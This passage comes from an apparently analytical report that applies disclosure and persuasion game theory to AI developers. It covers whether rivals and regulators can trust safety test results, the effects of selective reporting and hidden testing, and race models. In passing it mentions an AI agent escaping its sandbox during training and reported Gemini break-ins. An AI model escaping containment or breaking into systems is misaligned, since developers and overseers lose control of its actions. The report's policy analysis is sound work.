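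A may still hide results more often as testing becomes more common, because it more often has a result to hide. The probability that A has a result and hides it, qt, rises from 21% when q is 50% to a peak of 25% when q is 75%, then falls to 9% when q is 99%.

Suspicion also hurts a developer that has no result. When q is 90%, B responds to its silence as if the risk were 0.24, although the average risk is 0.5 when a developer has run no test. The developer might want to correct this, but it cannot prove that it has no result.

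Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies, whose trials produce important results at times that outsiders cannot predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a company almost always has some useful information about its own earnings. AI developers resemble both cases. If a company always tests its models before release, its rivals know that results exist, and q is close to 1. They may have no idea that an agent escaped its sandbox during training, so q is much lower for incidents. For example, until a newspaper inquired about Gemini's break-ins, most outsiders had no particular reason to infer anything from Google's silence.

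Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, notes that several later models share Dye's central result that unraveling fails when the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. The receiver's uncertainty also lets a sender show the worst results from a larger pool, and it may benefit whoever does the testing. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximizing certifier leaves some sellers untested, which recreates the conditions of Dye's model. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers took.

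### What silence means when the motive is in doubt

So far B has known that A wants to raise the alarm. If A wants to hide danger instead, as it might from a regulator, the results are reversed. With q at 50%, A reveals estimates below 0.59 and hides those above it, and silence raises the regulator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.59. With q at 90%, silence raises it to 0.76. Whether silence is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on whether the developer is thought to exaggerate danger or conceal it.

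B may not know which kind of developer A is. Suppose B is certain that A has a result, but thinks there is a probability r that A wants to exaggerate the danger and a probability 1 − r that it wants to conceal it. Let v be B's estimate after silence. An exaggerating A hides results below v, and a concealing A hides results above v. For v to be the average of everything hidden, the two groups must balance:

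r × v² = (1 − r) × (1 − v)²

If the two motives are equally likely, v is 0.5. B's estimate is then the same as before the test, and A hides its result half the time even though B knows the result exists. Unraveling fails completely here because B does not know which result A would least like to reveal.

Even a little doubt about A's motive lets an exaggerating A hide low results. If B is 90% sure that A wants to exaggerate, v is 0.25, and A can hide every result below that. This is close to the threshold of 0.24 when B was sure of A's motive but only 90% sure that A had a result. If B has both doubts, the threshold rises to about 0.31.

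A developer may also want to alarm its rivals while reassuring its regulators, and both can see when it stays silent in public. B will usually learn more if it asks A directly and gets no answer, because B then knows that the silence is meant for a competitor.

### Costs and secrets

A may keep quiet because disclosure is costly. Smith attributes the basic models to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), who add a fixed cost, c, to disclosure. Suppose again that B knows A has a result and that A wants to exaggerate the danger, and suppose c is measured on the same scale as B's estimate of the risk. If A reveals only results above t, B estimates the risk at t/2 when A is silent. At the threshold, A's gain from disclosing, t − t/2, must equal c, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, A withholds every result below 0.2, and if c is 0.5 or more, A discloses nothing.

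In these models, A would prefer to commit to never disclosing. B's estimates are right on average whatever A does, so disclosing harms A without making B more worried on average. But B is worse off if A never discloses, because it can no longer tell which risks are serious.

A fixed cost is a reasonable way to represent an auditor's fee, but it is less suitable for secrets, because disclosing a more serious finding may give more away. To prove that its model can break into a secure network, for example, A might have to show how the model does it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of selective disclosure for managers who have both kinds of information. Smith also cites evidence that companies often redact parts of the contracts they have to file, and that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates on calls with investors. If B knows that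 A has valuable secrets, it should infer less from A's silence.

More developers do not necessarily mean more warnings. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, each sender may disclose less if the others disclose more, and the receiver can end up worse off with more senders. Developer A might not pay to report a fault in a common training method if it expects a third developer to do so. When concealment costs money instead, disclosure by one sender can encourage others to disclose.

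Real companies volunteer bad news about themselves more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or may fear being sued for keeping quiet, whereas the managers in the models care only about the immediate share price. An AI developer might have similar reasons to disclose an embarrassing incident, so B can't assume that A will hide every result it dislikes.

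### Choosing not to test

A developer can also avoid having anything to disclose by not testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that a seller will test its product and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but might not test if disclosure is mandatory.

This example uses the test from the first section, in which an alarm raises the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 36% and a quiet result lowers it to about 6%. This time A wants to convince a regulator, whose initial estimate is also 10%, that A's model is safe.

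Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary. The regulator then has to suspect that a silent A is hiding an alarm. If it assumed instead that a silent A had not tested its model, A could test secretly and report the result only if it was quiet, and the regulator's estimate would average 6.4% instead of 10%. Given the regulator's suspicion, A's best response is to run the test and report any quiet result.

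If the law requires A to disclose every result, and the regulator trusts A to obey, silence means only that A has not run the test. The regulator's estimate of the probability of danger stays at 10%. Testing would leave that estimate at 10% on average, so even a small expense is enough to deter A from testing. If the regulator intervenes when the estimate passes 30%, A has a stronger reason not to test, because an alarm would bring intervention and a result without an alarm would gain A nothing. A duty to disclose may therefore leave everyone less informed unless it comes with a duty to test.

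Steven Shavell (1994) studied sellers who must pay to acquire information. If buyers cannot see how much a test would cost, they cannot tell whether a silent seller found it too expensive or is hiding a bad result. As in Dye's model, a seller with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing it.

A can also choose a test that reveals only what A wants to know. In Escudé's model, the sender investigates in secret and then reports what it found. If the sender can prove news that is better than what the receiver already believes, the receiver learns everything the sender learned. The sender can still influence the receiver by choosing not to learn some things.

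Suppose A wants B to pause, and B initially thinks a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous but will pause if that probability reaches 30%. With a perfect test, B would pause only for the 10% of systems that are dangerous. A could instead choose a cruder test that, out of 1,000 systems, would flag all 100 dangerous ones and about 233 (26%) of the 900 safe ones. A flagged system would then have a 30% chance of being dangerous, just enough for B to pause. Without A hiding anything, B would pause for a third of all systems, more than three times as often as with a perfect test.

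DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (*Test Design and Minimum Standards*, 2019) study sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose its result. They expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate such a market, and find that a planner could give the market more information by raising the standard for certification. So when A can choose its own test, B has to judge whether A could have run a more informative one, even if B trusts every result A shows it.

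## Theory: checkable evidence that is cherry-picked

Even if every alarm that developer A shows its rival B is genuine, an alarm's value as evidence depends on how many tests A ran to get it, which B may be unable to check.

### Showing K results out of N

The standard model of this problem goes back to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues adapt it for a laboratory experiment. A sender has N results and can show a receiver up to K of them. Both sides know N and K. The receiver wants its response to match the truth, while the sender wants the strongest possible response, whatever the truth is.

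If A wants B to take as much care as possible, it shows the K most alarming results. B takes more care the more alarming the results are, so A cannot do better by showing milder ones. B expects this, and assumes that no result A left out was more alarming than the mildest one it showed. Other equilibria exist, including some in which A shows fewer than K results, but Farina and colleagues prove that this is the only one in which B always responds more strongly to more alarming evidence.

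Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) point out in *Strategic Sample Selection* that without a limit on how much A can show, disclosure unravels as in the previous section. Farina and colleagues suggest that the limit may arise because the receiver can take in only so much, or because the sender cannot verify everything. An AI developer may also limit what it shows to protect its secrets.

### What a selected alarm is worth

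In the first section's example, the test raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One alarm from a single planned test increases B's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 36%, above its 30% threshold.

Now suppose A runs the test ten times and shows B one alarm. B learns only that at least one of the ten tests raised an alarm. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, if the model is dangerous, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore

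0.999 ÷ 0.651 = 1.53

and B's odds go from 1 to 9 to 1.53 to 9, a probability of about 15%. With fifty tests, a safe model would also produce at least one alarm 99.5% of the time. The ratio is then 1.005 and B's estimate stays at about 10%, where it began. Even three tests are enough to bring the estimate down to 26%, which is too low for B to act on.

Showing more alarms helps, but only if their number is large compared with what a safe model would produce by chance. Suppose A gives B a complete report of ten tests, of which five raised an alarm and five did not. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 5 and each quiet test multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is

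(0.5/0.1)⁵ × (0.5/0.9)⁵ = 165

which raises B's estimate to about 95%. If A instead picks five alarms from fifty tests, B learns only that there were at least five. A dangerous model would practically always produce that many, but a safe one would do so 57% of the time. The ratio is 1.76 and B's estimate rises to just 16%.

| Tests A ran | B's estimate after one selected alarm | B's estimate after five selected alarms |
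|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 15% | 98% |
| 20 | 11% | 72% |
| 30 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 10% | 16% |

Five alarms picked from ten tests are slightly more convincing than a complete report of ten tests with five alarms, because some of the five hidden results may also be alarms. If the five alarms were picked from fifty tests, the hidden results could reverse the conclusion. A safe model averages five alarms in fifty tests and a dangerous one averages twenty-five, so a complete report with exactly five alarms would reduce the probability of danger to almost zero.

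These figures all assume that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is dangerous, one test's result does not help us predict the others. Tests of a single model often are not independent, because they may share prompts, scoring software or a flaw in the setup that makes the model look dangerous every time.

Dependence between tests makes selection less harmful, but it also makes a large number of alarms weaker evidence. If all ten tests always give the same result, one alarm picked from the ten raises B's estimate to 36%, the same as an alarm from a single planned test, and ten alarms out of ten raise it no further. If the ten tests fall into two groups, and the tests within each group always agree, A has in effect run two tests, and one selected alarm raises B's estimate to about 30%. So B needs to know how much the tests had in common as well as how many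 there were.

### Discounting correctly and being misled

When B receives selected evidence, it loses information if it allows for the selection and draws false conclusions if it doesn't. As in the first section, B loses 30 units by pausing but avoids a loss of 100 if the system is dangerous. The two responses lead to very different results, as the table shows for 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous.

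| What A does and how B reads it | Dangerous systems B pauses for | Safe systems B pauses for | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports one planned test, and B believes it | 50 | 90 | 800 |
| A picks an alarm from ten tests, and B allows for this | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A picks an alarm from ten tests, and B takes it for a planned test | 100 | 586 | −10,600 |

A receiver that correctly discounts A's evidence to account for selection makes calibrated estimates. When it estimates a 15% chance that a system is dangerous, about 15% of such systems are. But it ends up no better off than if A had shown it nothing. A receiver that overlooks the selection catches nearly every dangerous system, but it pauses so often for safe ones that it would have been much better off ignoring A.

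This depends on B's threshold. If B were willing to pause at 12%, it would do so whether or not it allowed for the selection, so overlooking the selection would do no harm. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), an earlier draft of the 2021 paper, describes another case in which overlooking selection is harmless. The receiver is initially indifferent between its two options, the errors in the evidence are symmetric, and the sender secretly shows the higher of two results. The receiver then accepts more false claims but misses fewer true ones, and these effects exactly cancel.

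### What selection costs an honest developer

Often B will not know whether A selects its evidence. Suppose half of all developers are honest, meaning they plan one test and report its result whatever it is. The others run ten tests and report an alarm if they get one.

If the system is dangerous, B will hear of an alarm from 50% of honest developers and 99.9% of selective ones, or 75% overall. If it is safe, the figures are 10% and 65%, or 38% overall. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so an alarm raises B's estimate to only 18%. B does not pause, even when an honest developer sends a true warning, although it would have paused if it had known how A got the result.

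One alarm would bring B to its 30% threshold only if about 93% of developers were honest. The share has to be this high because selective developers report alarms much more often than honest ones. If 7% of developers are selective, they produce about a third of all alarms about safe systems.

Now suppose B is 93% sure that A is honest. A reports an alarm, B pauses, and the system turns out to be safe. An honest developer would have raised this false alarm 10% of the time and a selective one 65% of the time, so B's confidence in A's honesty becomes

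(0.93 × 0.10) ÷ (0.93 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.65) = 67%

A's next alarm will raise B's estimate of the danger to only about 21%, and B will carry on. A single false alarm has this effect even though most honest alarms from this test are false, as the first section showed.

Trust falls even if the alarm proves true, as with the alarmist in the section on warnings that cannot be checked. B's confidence that A is honest drops from 93% to 87%, and the next alarm brings its estimate to 27%, which is still too low. Quiet results restore trust. If B's confidence has fallen to 67% and A then reports quiet tests of two systems that prove safe, B's confidence returns to about 93%. A selective developer could earn trust in the same way by suppressing a few alarms, like the opportunist in Sobel's model.

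Selective reporting may also hurt the developer that does it. If A could commit to reporting one planned test, B would pause for 14% of systems. Once B expects A to pick from ten tests, B never pauses, so A has run nine more tests and lost its influence. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses the term "credibility crisis" for this kind of situation, where the researcher's freedom to manipulate evidence harms both the researcher and the evaluator. Both would gain from strict procedures that credibly prevented manipulation, such as registering tests in advance. Running only one test would not solve A's problem, because B could not see that A had stopped there.

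### When a larger pool makes evidence more informative

A little selection can make disclosed evidence more informative. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, ask how much freedom an informed party should have to choose what it discloses. They find that rules limiting this freedom make disclosures more informative under certain circumstances, though the strictest rule is not always the best. According to Farina and colleagues, Fishman and Hagerty show that when each result is either good or bad and the sender can reveal one, the receiver may at first learn more as the number of available results (N) grows, then less.

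Farina and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A sender with a weak case is more likely to find a result in a larger pool that makes it look like a sender with a strong case, which they call the imitation effect. But having nothing good to show is also more revealing when the pool is larger, which they call the revelation effect.

They measure informativeness by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's response, which is 1 if the receiver always learns the truth and 0 if it learns nothing. In the example with A and B, the correlation is 0.35 if A runs one test, 0.39 if it can choose from two, 0.22 if it can choose from ten and 0.02 if it can choose from fifty. So on this measure B would do best to let A choose from two tests.

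Farina and colleagues calculate the same measure for an experiment in which the evidence is a set of balls, each marked with one of four letters. The most favorable letter is 4.5 times as likely in one state as in the other.

| Results the sender can show (K) | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

A receiver who sees three results learns more if the sender picked them from ten than if the sender had only three. If the sender picks from fifty, it can nearly always find three results with the most favorable letter, so the receiver learns little. Farina and colleagues prove that when evidence can take only a limited number of values, informativeness eventually falls to zero as the pool grows and the number of results shown stays fixed. Informativeness always rises if the sender can show more results from the same pool.

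An average measure like this can hide large differences between receivers. With its 30% threshold, B gains 800 units per 1,000 systems if A runs one test, but only 120 if A picks from two, even though the correlation is higher with two. A much more cautious B can benefit when A has more tests to pick from. Suppose B pauses whenever it puts the chance of danger above 5%. A single test with no alarm would leave its estimate at 5.8%, so B would pause whatever the test found. If B knows that A ran ten tests and still has no alarm to show, its estimate falls almost to zero and it can safely continue.

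In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio and colleagues find a similar division when a researcher chooses the subjects most likely to benefit for a trial. An evaluator that demands strong evidence is worse off, but one that rejects a treatment only when the evidence is strongly negative is better off, because a bad result from favorable subjects is particularly convincing. The demanding evaluator is also worse off when the researcher runs several experiments and chooses which to report.

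### Scores instead of alarms

Many tests produce a score instead of an alarm, and selection can then help the receiver however large the pool is. Di Tillio and colleagues (2021) study a receiver that sees the true value plus random noise. If A shows the highest of N scores, that score tends to exaggerate the true value, but B can correct for this by subtracting the average exaggeration. The score's usefulness to B then depends on how widely the highest score varies around its average.

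Whether selection harms B depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, very large errors are extremely rare, and the noise in the highest of ten scores has a standard deviation of about 0.59. The selected score is then more informative than a random one. If the noise is exponentially distributed, large errors are more common, the standard deviation rises to about 1.24, and selection harms B. Di Tillio and colleagues identify the Gumbel distribution as the dividing line, because selection then raises the score by a fixed amount without changing its spread.

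They also show that as the pool grows without limit, the single highest score would eventually reveal the exact truth if the noise is normal, although they warn in their 2017 draft that this happens extremely slowly. With some other kinds of noise, B never learns the exact truth, however many tests A runs.

These results are consistent with the alarm picked from fifty tests being worthless. An alarm is the most extreme result that test can give, and a safe model will eventually produce one. When the test gives a score, a dangerous model can still score higher than a safe one. For example, a safe model might get through the first steps of a simulated cyberattack if A runs the test often enough, but might never complete the attack.

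An alarm can also remain strong evidence after cherry-picking if a safe model almost never sets it off. Suppose a stricter test raises an alarm for only 5% of dangerous models but for just one safe model in 10,000. One alarm from a planned test would raise B's estimate of the probability of danger to 98%. If A picked the alarm from fifty tests, the estimate would still be 95%, because a safe model would produce at least one alarm in fifty tests only 0.5% of the time. Selection weakens evidence most when the evidence is already weak. B can put an upper limit on this effect, because the chance that a safe model produces at least one alarm is at most the number of tests times the chance of a false alarm on each.

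To rely on one high score, however, B would need to know how many tests A ran and how common extreme errors are. B cannot learn either from the few results A shows, and for a new kind of test, even A may not know how common extreme errors are.

B also needs to know which way A wants to mislead it. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that showing the highest result and showing the lowest cannot both be worse for B than showing a random one. Suppose someone runs two tests and tosses a coin to decide whether to show B the higher or the lower result. If B doesn't know how the coin fell, it has seen a random result. Telling B how the coin fell gives it more information, which cannot leave it worse off on average, so at least one kind of selection must be as good as a random result or better.

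An alarm is worth far more from a company that would have preferred to hide it than from one that wanted to find it. In the example with A and B, if A wants to raise the alarm and picks from two tests, B gains 120 per 1,000 systems. If A wants to hide the danger but must show one of the two results, it will show an alarm only when both tests raised one. Such an alarm raises B's estimate to 74%, and B gains 1,480. The two gains average 800, the same as B's gain from one random test.

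### Hidden testing

So far B has known how many tests A ran, or at least the possible numbers. In practice A may decide how many to run as it goes along, and B sees only the results A chooses to show.

Suppose B pauses whenever it sees an alarm, and A gains from the pause whether or not its system is dangerous. A's first test has a 14% chance of raising an alarm. If it doesn't, the chance for the second test is 12.3%, and with more tests without an alarm the chance falls toward 10%, the rate for a safe model. A will therefore stop after one test without an alarm only if each test costs between 12.3% and 14% of what A would gain from B's pause. If a test costs less than 10% of that gain, A will keep testing until it gets an alarm, which takes ten tests on average even for a safe model. If the pause would give A a lead of several weeks, rerunning an automated test probably costs much less than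 10% of the gain.

So B would lose out by pausing at every alarm. In equilibrium, it could pause after only some alarms, rarely enough that A gains nothing by running more than two or three tests. If a test costs 1% of what A gains from a pause, B would pause after only about 9% of the alarms it saw. If tests cost less, B would have to pause less often.

Farina and colleagues also consider a random N that only the sender knows. They show that the main effects of a larger pool remain in a simple case where the sender discloses one result, which is either good or bad. In their 2017 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to harm the receiver. This is clearest for the Gumbel distribution, where selection does no harm if B knows N, because B can subtract the exact exaggeration. If B does not know N, it cannot tell how much to subtract.

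Hidden testing can also force a sender to do more tests than it would like. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, describes a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which a sender decides in advance how much costly research to do. If the receiver cannot see how much it did, the sender may do extra research to counter the suspicion that it is showing only the best results. For the Gumbel distribution, Di Tillio and colleagues call this a pure rat race. In that case, the receiver expects the extra tests and discounts them completely, so the sender wastes everything it spent on them and would be better off if it could promise not to run them.

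B can exploit selection where it makes scores more accurate. In the 2021 paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that when the sender needs very few resources to run tests and the receiver needs many to examine results, the receiver may do best by agreeing to look at just one result. The sender then has a strong incentive to run a huge number of tests, and its best score reveals almost everything. If the receiver agreed to look at any number of results, it would have to examine everything the sender produced. The one-result policy works when the noise is normally distributed, but with a simple alarm it would leave B with no information.

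In a paper marked as preliminary, Lou studies a sender who must disclose every test from the first up to some point and can hide only the later ones. This rule would greatly help B. If A's first nine tests were quiet and the tenth raised an alarm, A would have to show all ten to disclose the alarm, and B's estimate would fall to about 0.3%.

But even under this rule, the receiver cannot take an encouraging result at face value. In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise, and the dean at first thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the professor's research is good. All good research and 3/8 of bad research would pass a test. A pass would increase the dean's estimate to 2 in 5, which is enough for a small raise. However, the professor could then secretly run a second, perfect test. He would show both results and get a big raise if the research passed, but show only the first result if it failed.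 A dean who sees only the first result will therefore suspect that the second test went badly.

The professor can avoid this by choosing a harder test at the start, one that only 1/16 of bad research would pass. A pass would then raise the dean's estimate to 4 in 5, enough for the big raise, and the professor would have no reason to run another test. An AI developer in the same position should choose a test strict enough that an alarm alone would persuade its rival to do everything the developer wants. Suppose A instead used a weaker test, such as the crude one in the previous section that brings B exactly to its 30% threshold. If stronger evidence could have won A a longer pause, B would wonder why A had not followed up the alarm with a better test.

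Lou notes that several other economists, including Herresthal (2022) in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, study senders that test secretly, decide after each result whether to continue, and then choose what to reveal. None of these senders can prove that they have stopped testing.

### Unfavorable evidence that makes a sender look honest

B cannot rely on a mixture of alarms and quiet tests to recognize an honest report, because a selective developer can include quiet tests to appear honest. Dziuda (2011), in *Strategic argumentation*, studies an expert who receives a set of arguments for and against two options. The expert can prove that each argument is genuine but not that he has disclosed them all. In every equilibrium, a biased expert includes some arguments against the option he prefers, and the decision maker ignores them.

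Jiang explains that the biased expert in Dziuda's model reveals some unfavorable arguments so that his report looks like an honest expert's. Honest experts in the model always reveal everything, so the decision maker discounts their reports less. A biased expert can benefit from that trust only if he passes as one of them, and a report with no unfavorable arguments would give him away.

Suppose half of all developers run ten tests and report them all. The others run fifty and, if they can, report five alarms and five quiet tests as though they had run no others. If B were sure that this report was complete, it would put the probability of danger at 95%. But an honest developer will seldom get exactly five alarms, while a selective one can produce this report for every dangerous model and 57% of safe ones, so B's estimate is about 20%. If the selective developer had shown only the five alarms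 and B had recognized the report as selective, the estimate would have been 16%. Adding the quiet tests therefore gains the developer very little.

Jiang finds that a sender may include unfavorable evidence even when no honest senders exist. In his model, a hedge fund can leave out the early part of its trading record but must show everything after that. Some funds show early losses that they could have left out, instead of starting the record just before their best run, and investors respond as if those losses were not there. The funds do this because, if every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of silence that funds with slightly poor records would prefer to reveal them. An AI developer that published its test results only from a certain date onward would be in a similar position. Its rivals could never be sure that the published record went back to the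 beginning, however long it was.

In *Strategic Argumentation*, an earlier draft of Dziuda's paper, a decision maker who hears many arguments from an expert can infer that he is biased, and she bases her choice solely on how many of them favor his side. Otherwise she ignores his report. The draft also finds that the more she expects the expert to be honest, the more a biased expert exaggerates. If AI developers as a group had a reputation for honesty, honest warnings would therefore be more persuasive, but a selective developer would also gain more by imitating them.

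## Models of AI races with private or delayed information

So far, this report has treated developer A's gain from slowing its rival B as a number fixed in advance. Models of AI races derive that gain from the competition, in which a developer that falls behind loses profits or the whole prize, and a disaster ends the race for everyone. But most of these models can't represent a private warning, because they assume that every developer already knows how dangerous the technology is. A developer in these models may not know how far its rival has got, whether the rival has stopped, or whether it would ever stop.

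### Two laboratories with private warning systems

The exception is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It models two competing laboratories, each with its own early warning system and private evidence of risk. Each laboratory decides whether to share its evidence and whether to take on a costly safety project. In the paper, the race itself produces the suspicion of exaggeration described in the first section.

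The abstract states two results without payoffs or proofs. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories keep their action thresholds too high because they fear losing their position in the race, and even compelling warnings do not lead to coordinated safety work. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as current conditions.

The first section's numbers, which are not the paper's, show one way thresholds could get stuck. B's threshold is 30% if it expects A to pause and 40% if it expects A to carry on. Suppose the same is true of A, and that an honest alarm, which both companies fully believe, raises both estimates of the danger to 36%. Both companies will pause if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to race, both will race and confirm those expectations. Two companies with a history of racing could therefore carry on despite evidence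 that would lead two companies with a history of restraint to pause.

A second independent alarm would raise both estimates to 74% and free the companies from the trap. But if each company lost 60 units by falling behind, instead of 10, the higher threshold would be 90%, and they would need a third alarm. This example involves no distrust, so making warnings more believable would not be enough to solve the problem.

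The second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. This agrees with the arithmetic of selection in the previous section. According to the abstract, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

A likely reason is that a rival who can soon check a warning will soon discover an exaggeration. If B can run A's test on a similar model in two weeks, A can gain about two weeks by exaggerating, and then B will stop believing A. If B is a year behind, the same exaggeration might gain A most of a year. That would be unfortunate, because warnings from a developer well ahead of its rivals are the hardest to check but could save the most time. A rival close behind needs a warning less, since it is about to find the danger anyway.

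The paper also assesses whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning a laboratory could not gain by gaming them. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for AI scheming. The abstract does not specify how close to verification a rival has to be.

### Waiting to see whether a rival has stopped

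A could also stop to show that it takes the danger seriously, but B might not find out for some time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this delay. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster may end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one is still advancing. Both firms know the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes.

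If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes too far. Each stops by the point where further progress would no longer be worth the risk even if its rival stood still, because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news is delayed, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues as well. Fudenberg and Koh describe the delay by a rate ω, so that news of a stop takes 1/ω on average. In their main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, the hazard is λ, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium if ω is below

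rα ÷ (λ − α + β)

The example uses r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/15. If these are yearly rates, two rational firms might race forever only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Delay alone therefore does little harm in this example.

It does much more harm when the firms do not trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that either firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational firm can stop first and hope that the other will follow, or both can stop on a known date. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also tempts a firm to ignore the date and keep racing until it has seen the other stop.

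Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. With the same yearly rates, the outcome depends on the average delay:

| Average delay in seeing a stop | Outcome between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Over 2.3 years | They may both stop at once or race until disaster |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | They always race until disaster |
| Under 7 months | They may still race until disaster, but this becomes less likely as news gets faster |

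In this model, cutting the news delay from three years to one would make matters worse, and only a much bigger cut would help. Even if news were almost instant, the model guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 30%.

An 8% chance is very little trust, but it can be enough in this example because racing is so dangerous. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 years. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the minimum trust needed for stopping first to be worthwhile, even with instant news, would rise from about 5% to 13%. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, so if the hazard were below that, the firm would keep going even after it saw its rival stop.

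A private warning would matter here. If A knew that the hazard was 1 but B believed it was 0.4, B would not stop, even if it heard immediately that A had. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that both firms know the hazard. In their model, B doubts whether A will ever stop rather than whether A's evidence is sound.

In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up the lesson as "trust, but verify". He wants companies to share information about the state of their AI development, along with tools for checking that information and any slowdown. The model supports checks on whether a rival has stopped, provided they are quick enough, but it can't be used to judge how much shared test results would help.

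Permanent stopping is also a strong assumption, since an AI developer can restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support an earlier stop, but might also make the race go further.

### Pacing when capabilities are hidden

A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, safety work advances at a fixed speed g, and a firm's maximum development speed is 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, both firms face a hazard λ, which they both know. A firm paces when it advances at speed g along the safe level, and races when it advances at speed 1.

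The other symbols have the same meanings as before. If the hazard is constant above the safe level, two firms that start there and pace forever each get, per unit of current profit,

1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

because their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no risk of disaster. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time, and each firm gets

1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the second denominator is at least as large as the first, which means that

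λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard λ is below this, they cannot sustain joint pacing. If it is above, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. Permanent racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is above (1 − g)α, because the leading firm would then gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. When the hazard grows with distance above the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs and so favors pacing.

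Suppose the yearly rates are α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.125 and 0.25. If the hazard is 0.2, which is between the cutoffs, and neither firm ever changes its speed, firm A's payoffs in years of current profit are as follows.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| A races | 8.0 | 4.0 |

If the firms had to choose once and for all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, since A does better by racing whatever B does. Katzke and Futerman instead call a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, A can come to prefer joint restraint even though it cares only about profit. If B would see A racing and immediately race too, A could expect 4.0 from racing instead of 8.0, so it would do better by pacing, which gives it 5.7.

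This reasoning depends on B seeing what A does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability internally and deploying it. The rival cannot see the capability during that time. A can then race unseen for L years and build up a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if B races afterwards. In the example, racing in secret is worth

8 − 4e^(−L/8)

to A. This is 4.0 with no lag and approaches 8.0 as the lag grows. It passes 5.7 when L is about 4.5 years, so pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than that. The maximum lag depends heavily on the hazard:

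| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | They cannot keep pacing at any lag |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

The table also suggests what would happen if B disbelieved a warning. Suppose A's tests point to a hazard of 0.20, but B discounts them and thinks the hazard is 0.13. With a lag of one year, A would be willing to pace, but B would rather race in secret. Pacing has to be worthwhile for both firms, so the longest lag at which they would both pace depends on the more skeptical firm. This example goes beyond the paper, in which neither firm has evidence that the other lacks.

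Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the lag. The firms in their model care only about profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses from a disaster. On the other hand, the model assumes that safety work advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and that both firms know exactly where the safe level is. Real developers could disagree about how fast safety work is advancing and about what level is safe.

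### When a warning reveals how advanced the sender is

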